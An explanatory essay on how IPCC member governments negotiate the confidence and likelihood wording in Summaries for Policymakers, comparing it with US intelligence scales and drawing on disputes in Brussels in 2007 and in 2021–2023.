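# How governments negotiate the confidence wording of assessment findings

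## What confidence wording says and why governments care about it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose member governments oversee assessments of climate research. Scientists write its reports, but government delegations must agree on each report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line before it is published, including the words scientists use to say how sure they are. US intelligence agencies do something similar when they agree on a joint estimate, and states may one day have to do it for findings about artificial intelligence.

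The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science of climate change, which governments approved in 2021, contains the statement "Marine heatwaves have approximately doubled in frequency since the 1980s (high confidence)". "Approximately" has its ordinary meaning, but "high confidence" is a confidence level, a grade from a published scale that indicates how well supported the authors think the finding is. It does not mean that the doubling has an 80% or 90% chance of being real.

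The same sentence then gives a cause: human influence has "very likely" contributed to most of these heatwaves since 2006 or earlier. "Very likely" is a likelihood term, and it does stand for a number, a probability of 90% or more. The paragraph ends with references in curly brackets to the full chapters of the underlying report, where a reader who doubts the grade can look up the evidence. Both kinds of wording are usually called calibrated language.

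### The IPCC's scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the rules for these terms as a common approach for all the IPCC's authors. The sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, used it too. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high.

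No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement rise, but authors may give different levels to findings with the same pair of ratings. If robust evidence and medium agreement can justify either "medium" or "high", then a delegate who asks for "medium" is asking for a level the rules allow. The level already reflects a group's judgment when delegates first see it, because the authors had to agree on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that such groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. They also require the chapter to include a "traceable account" of how the authors weighed the evidence and agreement behind each key finding.

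When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and assign no confidence level. They should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting such a finding. The 2021 summary, for example, states low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones of all categories.

Likelihood terms describe the probability of an event or outcome. Authors may take the probability from statistics, from model results or from a survey of expert views. The full scale is this:

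| IPCC likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (additional term) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (additional term) | more than 50% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (additional term) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

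Anything "very likely" is also "likely", because the "likely" range extends to 100%. Changing "very likely" to "likely" therefore weakens a true finding without making it false. An author who objects to the change can argue only that the new wording leaves out something the authors know.

Under IPCC guidance, authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence level unstated. "Very likely" on its own therefore implies at least high confidence. But the 2021 summary says that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950, with a faster rate since the 1980s, and then adds "medium confidence" in brackets. It is hard to tell whether the brackets apply to both claims or only to the faster rate. If they apply to both, the sentence departs from the guidance. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of IPCC special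 reports, notes that critics have complained of inconsistent use and unclear distinctions between the likelihood and confidence scales, and that the IPCC had nonetheless left the framework as it was in 2010.

Above both scales is the statement of fact, a finding that carries no confidence or likelihood term because the authors hold it established. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow it where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. The best-known case opens the findings of the 2021 summary: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Jessica O'Reilly, in her chapter on uncertainty in De Pryck and Hulme (2022), *Part IV*, locates the point at which a claim becomes a fact in the removal of the calibrated term. Deleting two words in brackets can thus be the strongest change anyone makes to a sentence. (Deleting them for the sake of readability would look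 exactly the same on the page.)

### What changed in 2010

The same confidence levels have different meanings in the IPCC's 2007 report and in later ones. In 2007, each level stood for a numerical chance that a finding was correct, with "very high confidence" meaning at least 9 in 10 and "high confidence" about 8 in 10. The three working groups also expressed uncertainty differently in that report. Working Group I (physical science) relied mainly on likelihood, Working Group II (the impacts of climate change) mixed likelihood and confidence, and Working Group III (ways to limit climate change) used only ratings of evidence and agreement.

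In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended, among other things, that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Mastrandrea and colleagues then removed the numbers from the scale but kept its five level names. A confidence level now expresses how well supported a finding is relative to others, and authors who state a probability must use the likelihood scale and have grounds for the probability.

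The change is easy to defend scientifically, since "8 chances in 10" suggests a precision that a judgment about a mixed literature seldom has. But it makes negotiations harder to police. A number gives a disputed level a fixed meaning, so an author can ask a delegate whether he really thinks the chance is 5 in 10 and not 8. With a qualitative level, the dispute is over how robust the evidence is and how far the experts agree, and the author has to rely mainly on the traceable account.

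### Confidence and likelihood in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies work with a different pair of scales. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015); ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The version in force is the one signed on 2 January 2015, with later technical amendments on training and on the official who hears analysts' complaints. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list with entries up to March 2025, has no replacement for it, and recent Defense Intelligence Agency guidance still directs analysts to follow it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*. For probability, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

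| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The same words mean different things on the two scales. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "more likely than not" to an IPCC author. The US ranges also don't overlap, unlike the IPCC's. An analyst who puts the chance at 90% but accepts "likely" is therefore misusing the US scale, where "likely" stops at 80%. A body that wants to make quiet downgrades visible would do better with ranges that don't overlap.

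Under the directive, confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the basis for a judgment, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a rule that the IPCC's sentence on marine heatwaves would break. But the directive gives "high confidence" only as an example and does not define the levels. A National Intelligence University research paper, released by ODNI (2024) after a freedom-of-information request, attributes much confusion to the lack of definitions. Most agencies use high, moderate (or medium) and low. All of them look first at the quality of the sources, but some also weigh the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The paper, which uses information up to April 2019, also mentions an apparent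 habit of choosing "moderate" for most products.

Separate scales for likelihood and confidence are useful because two judgments can have the same odds but rest on evidence of different strength. Suppose two analysts each judge it likely, at about 70%, that a certain ship carried banned cargo. The first has the shipping papers, photographs from the port and long records of the route, which show that seven in ten sealed containers of this type held the banned goods. The second has one report from an untested informant. The first can write "likely" with high confidence and the second "likely" with low confidence. One new report could move the second analyst's estimate to 20% or 95%, while the first analyst's will probably stay near 70% until somebody opens the container. A minister who gets the second judgment has good reason to wait and ask for more evidence, while one who gets the first must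 decide on the odds as they are.

The two measures are not wholly independent, though. The university's paper contrasts two invented forecasts of an invasion. "Probably" with moderate confidence makes sense, but the paper calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. An analyst with so poor a basis for a judgment should not be almost certain of it. If negotiators lower the confidence in a judgment far enough, they also undermine its stated probability, even when they leave that word unchanged.

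### What a level is worth to a government

Approval gives a sentence a standing that no scientific paper has. In *Governmental Approval*, Kari De Pryck, a social scientist who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, writes that governments are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other international forums, especially in the talks under the UN climate convention. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a report from the Swiss news site cash.ch, similarly describes adopted findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

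A delegation that accepts "high confidence" will therefore find it awkward to argue, in later talks on emission cuts or money, that the science on that point remains open. It can still make that argument if the level is "medium". A government that wants faster cuts benefits from the higher level. De Pryck cites observers of the IPCC's early years who recorded many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to draw attention to the remaining uncertainties in order to delay action. Strong wording also helps the IPCC answer people who deny climate change. In Modern Ghana's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*, Jim Skea, the present chair, was asked how the IPCC could get its findings past claims that climate change is a hoax. He repeated the finding that human responsibility is "unequivocal", a reply that could hardly have been so short if the finding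 had only "medium confidence". Campaign groups have also begun to use approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where a government may be confronted with wording it agreed to.

None of this legally binds a government. After the IPCC approved its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put a statement in the meeting record saying that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference. Governments can therefore still question approved wording, though it is hard to do. But their fight over the timing of the next assessment suggests that approved findings carry weight in treaty talks. ABC Color's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026) reports accusations that Saudi Arabia and Russia are trying to delay that assessment until 2029, which would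 keep it out of the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, the review of collective progress due in 2028.

### Red lines and breach findings

Climate summaries seldom assign blame, and terms such as "human influence" name no government. De Pryck cites research finding that the approved language avoids implicating particular actors or sectors. She also describes a conflict in 2014 over the authors' proposed graph of emissions by country income group. The graph singled out no country, but it bore on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement.

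A finding about an AI red line would go much further. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that states have agreed to prohibit. (IPCC participants use the phrase differently, for a statement that a government will not accept.) A breach finding is a formal conclusion that a named state or company violated such a prohibition. It contains at least three claims: that the event happened, that the named state or company was responsible for it, and that the prohibition covers it. The experts might be very sure of the first claim and much less sure of the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to grade a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another, and the same practice would apply here. It would also give an accused party and its allies several confidence levels to dispute.

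Whether governments could move those confidence levels without new evidence depends on how the approval process affects the experts' wording. Sir John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's elected leadership, the Bureau, wrote in 2007 that no changes had been made to the summaries for political or ideological reasons. De Pryck and other social scientists doubt that. If Houghton was right, states could use the IPCC's procedure for breach findings with few changes. If he was wrong, a government taking part in the negotiation might get "high confidence" in its own guilt lowered to "medium" by refusing to agree for long enough.

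## How an IPCC sentence is approved, step by step

A government can wear down a confidence level only where the procedure lets it refuse the authors' wording, and for most of the years that an IPCC report takes to write, it cannot. The member governments wrote the rules themselves. The current text, IPCC (2013), is an appendix to the organisation's governing principles, and a factsheet that the IPCC revised in January 2024 still refers readers to it. Governments endorse the parts of a report in different ways:

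| Endorsement | What governments do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree section by section, about a page or less at a time | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws a whole assessment together, and the overview chapters of methodology reports |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text as a whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines | The full chapters of the underlying report |

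Delegations can control single words such as "very" only through approval. Each underlying report must state on its cover that it was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

### From the chapter to the draft summary

A chapter's authors first set the confidence level, based on their ratings of evidence and agreement. Governments have no vote on the level at this stage, but they have some influence over who sets it. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the working group's Bureau (its elected co-chairs and vice-chairs) picks the authors from those nominees or from elsewhere.

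Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then experts and governments comment on the second for at least eight. Each government sends one integrated set of comments. A ministry that finds "high confidence" too strong can say so and cite papers, but only the authors can change the level. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who had no part in writing it, so the authors may not simply ignore the comment. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council urged these editors to use their full authority to ensure that authors considered comments adequately. The following year, the Panel, which is the member governments meeting together, welcomed revised guidance on the editors' role (IPCC, 2011).

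After the Panel accepts the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses. A reader who notices that a chapter went from "high" to "medium confidence" between drafts can look for the comment that prompted the change and the authors' reason for making it. The record of the later negotiation is less complete.

The co-chairs of the working group are responsible for drafting the summary. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a Cambridge University Press book chapter based partly on interviews with participants, they usually bring two authors from each chapter into the drafting team. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of these drafting authors for the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied about a third. The team decides which findings to include and which to merge. A sentence that merges several findings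 needs its own confidence level, so the drafters may have to make a judgment that no single chapter made. Other chapter authors and reviewers can object if the drafters get it wrong.

Governments comment on the summary in writing twice, first alongside the second draft of the chapters and again on the final draft. The second round was already the practice when the Panel added it to the rules in 2011. The authors then revise the summary once more. According to *The Politics of Approval*, delegations often receive the revised text only a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour before. A government that objected to a confidence level in its written comments may find out only then whether the authors changed it.

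### In the plenary

The delegations meet as a working group, with the co-chairs presiding, and go through the summary one sentence at a time. Until this stage a government could only ask for a different confidence level, but now the sentence needs its consent. Any delegation may propose another level or refuse the one under discussion.

The authors attend to explain the science and to check that each proposed change agrees with the underlying report. Under the 2013 procedures, the scientists who lead each chapter "should be consulted" to ensure that the summary is fully consistent with the main report, but this does not give them a veto. In practice they have something close to one. *The Politics of Approval* describes them as the designated judges of whether a revision is in line with the report. Journalists at a 2007 session in Brussels likewise wrote, in the Associated Press article *Climate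 report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes*, that any change needed the approval of the scientists who had drafted the section. Overruling the authors would also undermine the plenary's own decision, since approval formally signifies that the summary is consistent with the full assessment.

But the authors can use this check only against wording that conflicts with the chapters. If a chapter gives a finding "very high confidence", they can reject "high confidence" in the summary. They have a much weaker case against a vaguer sentence, a sentence without a confidence level, or the removal of the sentence, because an omission doesn't contradict the chapters. *The Politics of Approval* likewise observes that the authors' role does not always prevent sentences from becoming vaguer or more ambiguous, or from disappearing.

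A delegation can refuse the authors' confidence level, the authors can refuse the delegation's, and neither can force the other to give way. When both hold firm, the only wordings left are those that state no level, so the level is likely to be deleted. An outsider can therefore infer very little from a deletion about who had the better argument.

Co-chairs try to avoid that outcome by moving a dispute out of the plenary. They can send it to a contact group, chaired by two delegates, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Or they can ask for a huddle, a short, informal meeting of the delegations that disagree. Either group can rewrite the sentence, including its confidence level, but the plenary still has to agree to the result, and a delegation that lost the argument in the smaller group can reopen it in plenary. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental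 Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) describes several huddles at the Panel's meeting in Bangkok that March, where delegations were arguing over the agenda and the calendar. South Africa worried there that informal consultations might leave some governments out. A delegation of one or two people has the same difficulty when a smaller group discusses a confidence level while the plenary moves on to the next paragraph.

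No rule sets when a contact group must start. A task group considered this in 2011 and agreed that prompt contact groups were important, but it concluded that a new rule would not help and left the timing to the chairs. A co-chair who waits until the last evening gives an advantage to the delegation most willing to work late.

### How consensus closes the text

The consensus rule is not absolute. *The Politics of Approval* quotes the principles that governments agreed after the first assessment, which oblige the plenary and the working groups to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". Read literally, this means the meeting could keep the authors' confidence level despite a single objector and record the objection.

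Chairs have good reason to avoid recording an objection, because it would show everyone which sentence a government means to dispute in later treaty talks. Delegations therefore usually negotiate until nobody objects, and the right to record a view serves mostly as a way to express disagreement, as it did for the American statement of 2018. Consensus requires no objection from the governments present, but absent governments cannot hold up a sentence, and only 106 of the IPCC's 195 members sent representatives to Bangkok.

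The record has gaps. At the Bangkok meeting, Germany and Belgium complained that the draft reports of earlier sessions did not name the speakers. France said this made it hard to understand what had happened. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of speakers on each side and suggested attributing each statement only to a "developed" or a "developing" country speaker. The Panel put off approving all three reports under discussion. An objector who wants publicity can ask for it under the rule on differing views, but notes taken by others in the room could still identify an objector who prefers to stay anonymous.

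The IPCC prints disagreement in one kind of document, the Technical Paper, which reuses material from earlier reports and does not go through line-by-line approval. A Technical Paper may carry a footnote with differing views from the final government review if the Bureau thinks it necessary. The procedures do not provide for a similar footnote in which authors disagree with the text of their own Summary for Policymakers.

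Once the working group has approved the summary, the full Panel cannot change it, so a government that did not contest a confidence level in the working group cannot get it changed at this stage. The Panel can note substantial disagreements and must then formally accept the report.

### When the chapters follow the summary

The underlying report comes up for acceptance after its summary. Delegations do not go through it line by line, and the authors remain responsible for its content. Under the 2013 procedures, the authors may still correct grammar, make small editorial changes, and make changes needed for consistency with the summary. They must list the consistency changes in writing, and the Panel receives the list when it is asked to accept the summary.

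After several years in which the summary had to follow the chapters, the chapters may now have to change to match the summary. That is sensible if the plenary has caught a real slip, such as a table that gives "medium confidence" where the text beside it gives "high". It is more worrying if the authors gave in to a lower level at four in the morning. The same rule would then put that lower level into the chapter, where later readers would take it for the authors' own assessment. The written list is the main protection against this, provided somebody compares it with the final draft.

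For the Synthesis Report, governments provisionally approve the summary line by line, then adopt the longer report section by section. Where the two are inconsistent, the authors amend the longer report, and Bureau members who did not write it check their work. The rules allow five to seven working days for this process. A separate protocol covers errors found after publication.

### Brussels, April 2007

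In April 2007 Working Group II met in Brussels to approve its summary on the impacts of climate change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows environmental talks, published the fullest account of the negotiation, *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007). Nearly 50 authors attended to help the delegations. The draft already included changes in response to written comments from governments and organisations, and its first page included the words "very high confidence that many natural systems are being affected by regional climate changes".

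China, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked for "high confidence". On the scale then in use, that would have lowered the stated chance of the finding being correct from at least 9 in 10 to about 8 in 10. France, Austria, Belgium, the UK, the United States, Germany, Canada and others opposed any departure from the authors' assessment. The UK then suggested replacing the confidence level with a likelihood term, "very likely", which also meant a chance above 90% and so would have kept the claim as strong. China opposed that too, which suggests that it objected to the strength of the claim rather than the scale.

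The authors defended "very high confidence". They argued that several independent lines of evidence pointed the same way, that each deserved "high confidence" by itself, and that together they justified a much higher level. A contact group led by Belgium and Sudan worked on the sentence but did not settle it, and the question returned to the plenary early on Friday, the day after the session was due to end. The authors went through the science again. The Chinese delegate replied that scientists in his delegation disagreed, and China and Saudi Arabia continued to oppose "very high".

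The authors then changed tactics. If the plenary removed "very", they wanted a footnote recording that they disagreed with the statement and that their own confidence was very high. They called it unprecedented in the IPCC for a government to question sound, widely used methods and the authors' work. They also asked the meeting to record a formal protest. In effect, they were claiming the same right to recorded dissent that governments have under the consensus rule.

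Near the end of the meeting the United States, which had earlier defended the authors' confidence level, suggested deleting it and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan proposed a footnote saying that the authors had very high confidence in the statement, and the authors strongly supported this. The final text has neither a confidence level nor a footnote. The Bulletin does not name anyone who blocked the footnote, but under consensus one firm objection would have been enough.

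The Associated Press described the American proposal as the compromise that ended an hours-long deadlock. David Karoly, one of the authors, told the agency that the report had come "very, very close" to not being accepted. Martin Parry, the working group's co-chair, denied that the editing had watered down the summary but conceded that "certain messages were lost".

Time pressure helped the objectors. Delegates did not reach the last two of the summary's five sections until after ten on the last scheduled evening, and they finished the text at ten the next morning. By then, anyone who insisted on "very high confidence" risked losing the whole summary over one confidence level. China was taking the same risk, but a government that wanted a weaker summary had less to lose if none was approved.

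China's gain is harder to identify. It kept "very high confidence", the authors' measure of their own certainty, out of the summary. But the remaining sentence makes an unqualified claim about natural systems. A reader used to the IPCC's later reports could take it for a statement of fact, which is stronger than the draft. The deletion probably succeeded because both the authors and the Chinese delegation could accept it without conceding the argument.

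Other disputes over the same part of the summary ended differently. Delegations disagreed about whether "some" or "many" types of water system were affected. The authors settled this by explaining that the evidence covered four of at least ten types, and Saudi Arabia proposed writing "the following" and listing them. When the United States wanted to replace "high confidence" with "emerging evidence" for the same finding, Austria and Norway defended the original level, and the working group agreed to a text that combined the two. The main dispute could not be resolved in either way, even though the 2007 confidence levels had numbers attached, because a delegation that rejects the authors' method can also reject their number.

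If the authors had agreed to downgrade the summary to "high confidence", the consistency rule would have given governments a reason to ask for "high" in the chapter too. Deleting the level avoided this, because a summary with no confidence level is consistent with any level in the chapter.

### Do independent lines of evidence add up?

Readers can check the reasoning with simple arithmetic. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and one line of evidence would by itself bring her to 80%. That line multiplies her odds by four. Two more lines of the same strength, if all three are fully independent, would each multiply her odds by four again, bringing them to 64 to 1.

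How much the second and third lines add depends on how far they overlap with the first:

| Effect of the second and third lines | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each multiplies the odds by 4 (fully independent) | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Each multiplies the odds by 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Each multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Neither changes the odds (fully redundant) | 4 to 1 | 80% |

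"Very high confidence" required at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, so the authors did not need the three lines of evidence to be completely independent. If each line supported "high confidence" by itself, together they reached "very high confidence" as long as the second and third each raised the odds by half. A critic defending "high confidence" would have to show that the lines overlapped too heavily to expect even that increase.

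Studies of glaciers, rivers and bird migration may overlap by relying on the same temperature records, and an error in those records would then affect all of them. The studies may also come from the same places. The approved summary acknowledged a lack of geographical balance in the data and a marked scarcity in developing countries. The Associated Press reported that the science rested on 29,000 sets of data, but data sets with a common flaw are not independent evidence, however many there are.

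A reader who already thinks the claim probable needs less new evidence to reach 80%, so a line of evidence that takes her there is weaker than it looks. If she starts at 2 to 1, each line only doubles her odds, and three independent lines bring her to 16 to 1, or 94%. The combined result falls below 90% only if she began above about 73%. This limits the argument but hardly favours China's position, since such a reader was fairly convinced before she saw any of the three lines.

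A more awkward objection is that the lines of evidence may not support the same claim. Evidence about glaciers shows most directly that glaciers are changing, and evidence about birds that birds are. If the three lines are treated as separate findings, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%, and the chance that at least two are right is just under 90%. "High confidence" would then be defensible for a sentence about "many natural systems". Treating the lines as evidence for a single claim seems to fit the finding better, because the finding was that a common cause, regional climate change, is at work across different systems, so a result for one system does bear on the others. But a delegation with a scientific case could have raised this objection, or the overlap between the data sets.

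The Bulletin's account of the dispute includes no such challenge from China, only a remark that Chinese scientists disagreed. The authors had offered a reason that others could test, and on most plausible assumptions it supports the confidence level they chose. The procedure gave no extra weight to that, because a delegation's refusal counts the same whether or not it comes with an argument.

### Where the seventh assessment stands

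The same rules will govern the next round of summaries. The Panel is supposed to review its procedures every five years, and it took up an overdue review in Bangkok. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), the Bureau had proposed 12 topics, including author selection, Review Editors, conflicts of interest and artificial intelligence. The list did not include line-by-line approval or the recording of differing views. Governments could not agree to state that the procedures "have worked well", and postponed the review to future sessions "as appropriate".

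The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and its authors are already drafting. But governments still have not decided when the three working groups will deliver their reports. The Panel failed to settle the question for the sixth time in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables that came out of that meeting:

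| Option | Physical science (I) | Impacts and adaptation (II) | Limiting climate change (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the global stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in November 2028. Even under those options, only the physical science report would be out before the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June. European countries and small island states are among those that want all three reports in 2028. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time so that scientists from poorer countries can contribute properly, according to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Joyce Kimutai, who represents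 Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". Whatever other motives some governments may have, this concern deserves to be taken seriously, because a delegation without time to read a draft cannot judge its confidence levels.

The Addis Ababa session resumed online at the start of December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that it ended on 4 December with a budget for 2027 but no timetable. In its press release, the IPCC welcomed the fact that work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

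The Panel is now due to discuss the timetable in Singapore in March 2027. At the same session it will consider the special report on climate change and cities, the first report of the cycle (Europa Press, *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*, 2026). That report's Summary for Policymakers is therefore the next one due for line-by-line approval. Under all four timetable options, the physical science summary follows in April or May 2028. The Synthesis Report is due in the second half of 2029, under a January 2024 decision that IPCC (2025) confirmed.

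## What delegations do to a confidence term, and how authors answer

In Brussels, China asked for a lower confidence level, and the working group eventually deleted the level. Many delegations instead want a sentence to sound more certain. Delegations also ask authors to add cautious phrases, limit a claim to certain regions, or split it so that each part gets its own confidence level. Authors accept some of these requests and refuse others, often for reasons that an outsider can check.

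### The dispute over "unequivocally"

The IPCC's central finding has grown stronger. In 1995 its scientists reported a "discernible human influence on global climate". They called human activity the "likely" cause of most recent warming in 2001, the "very likely" cause in 2007 and the "extremely likely" cause in 2013. When about 300 delegates met online in July 2021 to approve the next physical science summary, the draft headline had no confidence or likelihood term. It read "human influence has warmed the climate system", which under the IPCC's rules is a statement of fact.

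According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *54th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-54)* (2021), Luxembourg proposed stronger wording, "observed warming of the climate system is unequivocally caused by human influence". The Netherlands, France, the UK, Ireland, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis and others supported it, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. The authors offered "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate system". This kept Luxembourg's term but applied it only to the claim that people had caused some of the observed warming, whereas Luxembourg's sentence could be read as blaming them for all of it.

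Some delegations also wanted to specify which parts of the climate were changing. The text became "human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Delegates regarded naming these three as a compromise, because the link to human influence was unequivocal for them. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India said the levels of confidence and likelihood differed across the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, co-chair of Working Group I, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. Saudi Arabia then accepted the sentence with a small editorial change.

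India's objection had some basis in the approved summary, which rates human influence as "extremely likely" to be the main driver of warming in the upper ocean, but greenhouse gases as only "very likely" to be the main driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. However, "main driver" means responsible for more than half of the change, while the headline states only that humans have caused warming. It is possible to be certain that humans contributed and less certain that they caused more than half. The authors could therefore consistently give likelihoods in the detailed paragraphs and state a fact in the headline.

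Under the IPCC's rules, "unequivocal" added nothing, since the draft was already a statement of fact. The word is on neither the confidence scale nor the likelihood scale. Saudi Arabia had complained about such uncalibrated language at the start of the session, and Masson-Delmotte had answered that using it for statements of fact followed past practice. But few readers know that a finding without a confidence term is meant as fact, and anyone can quote "unequivocal". In return, the causal claim no longer covered the whole climate system. The approved text mentions ice and living things only in the next sentence, which reports rapid changes without giving a cause.

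In January 2007, at a session in Paris, the same IPCC working group had chosen "unequivocal" over "evident" to describe warming itself, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007) records. By March 2023 governments had approved a headline that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming", which is close to what Luxembourg had proposed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records no objection to it. Governments have good reason to contest wording before they first approve it, because it is hard to reopen afterward.

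### Requests for more certainty than the authors have

In 2021 delegations asked for stronger wording in many other places. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the authors' reasons for refusing three of the requests:

| Draft wording, kept in each case | Request | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Virtually certain" that land will continue to warm more than the ocean | Germany asked why this was not a statement of fact | Natural variability can mask the warming for a time |
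| Human influence "very likely the main driver" of sea level rise | India wanted "sole driver" or "sole cause" | Several elements contribute, including ocean heat and melting ice |
| Human carbon dioxide emissions the "main driver" of ocean acidification | The Netherlands and Germany wanted "dominant driver" | "Main" already means more than 50%, and the claim is stronger than in the last assessment |

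The answer to Germany is the most convincing because it identifies a way the stronger sentence could turn out false. The answer to India is weaker. Human influence raises sea level largely through warmer oceans and melting ice, so pointing to them does not show another cause. On acidification, the authors told delegates in the same discussion that their best estimate was 100% human causation, so "main driver" understated their view.

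The authors have also sided with governments that opposed an addition. In January 2007, Canada, Germany and Switzerland asked for a reference to accelerating warming. China, New Zealand and South Africa opposed it because temperatures vary from decade to decade, and the authors supported them. But the working group agreed at that session to add that human activities were "very likely" behind the observed rise in methane.

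Delegations that oppose each other on other issues sometimes ask for the same thing. In 2021 Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia both asked about a sentence on how fast the climate system was gaining heat, and the authors responded by specifying "high confidence" for the increase. So a delegation's general position on climate policy is a poor predictor of what it will say about a particular sentence.

### Lowering a level, or weakening the words around it

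Direct challenges to a confidence level can fail quickly. In 2023 Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" attached to a sentence about the rapid rise in surface temperature over the past 50 years, and India asked for the sentence to be deleted. Hoesung Lee, then chair of the IPCC, reminded them that choosing the qualifiers was the authors' responsibility. The sentence was kept with one change. Saudi Arabia had proposed replacing "global warming" with "global surface temperature" to match the earlier report.

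If everyone accepted Lee's rule, delegations would never negotiate over a level, but they could still refuse the sentence that contains it, as China did in Brussels, or weaken the verb. In 2021 the authors had a rule for the verb, so they could accept a weaker one in one paragraph without having to accept it in another. Masson-Delmotte explained during the session that "projected" was for results from models and "will" was for results from several lines of evidence. Several delegations wanted the text to say that temperature "is projected to" increase instead of "will" increase. The authors refused because their assessment of future temperature rested on observations and other evidence as well as model projections. The United States and India made the same request about how much carbon dioxide land and oceans "will take up", and the approved text changed to "projected to take up" because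 that paragraph did rest on projections.

Adding a confidence level can also weaken a sentence that had none because the authors considered it a fact. Saudi Arabia asked for levels after every sentence in one 2021 paragraph. In 2023 India, supported by Mexico, noted that no level accompanied the statement that many countries had signalled an intention to reach net-zero emissions. An author replied that omitting it followed the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, and the text did not change. Readers can check what countries have announced, so a confidence level would have implied unwarranted doubt.

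Authors can also keep the confidence level and weaken the wording beside it. In February 2022, a Working Group II draft stated with "medium confidence" that climate hazards had contributed to prolonging existing violent conflicts. India, Brazil and Argentina opposed the sentence, while Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *55th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-55)* (2022). The authors offered a more careful version, which said that climate and weather extremes had had "a small, adverse impact" on the length, severity or frequency of existing conflicts within states in some assessed regions, but that socio-economic conditions were the dominant drivers.

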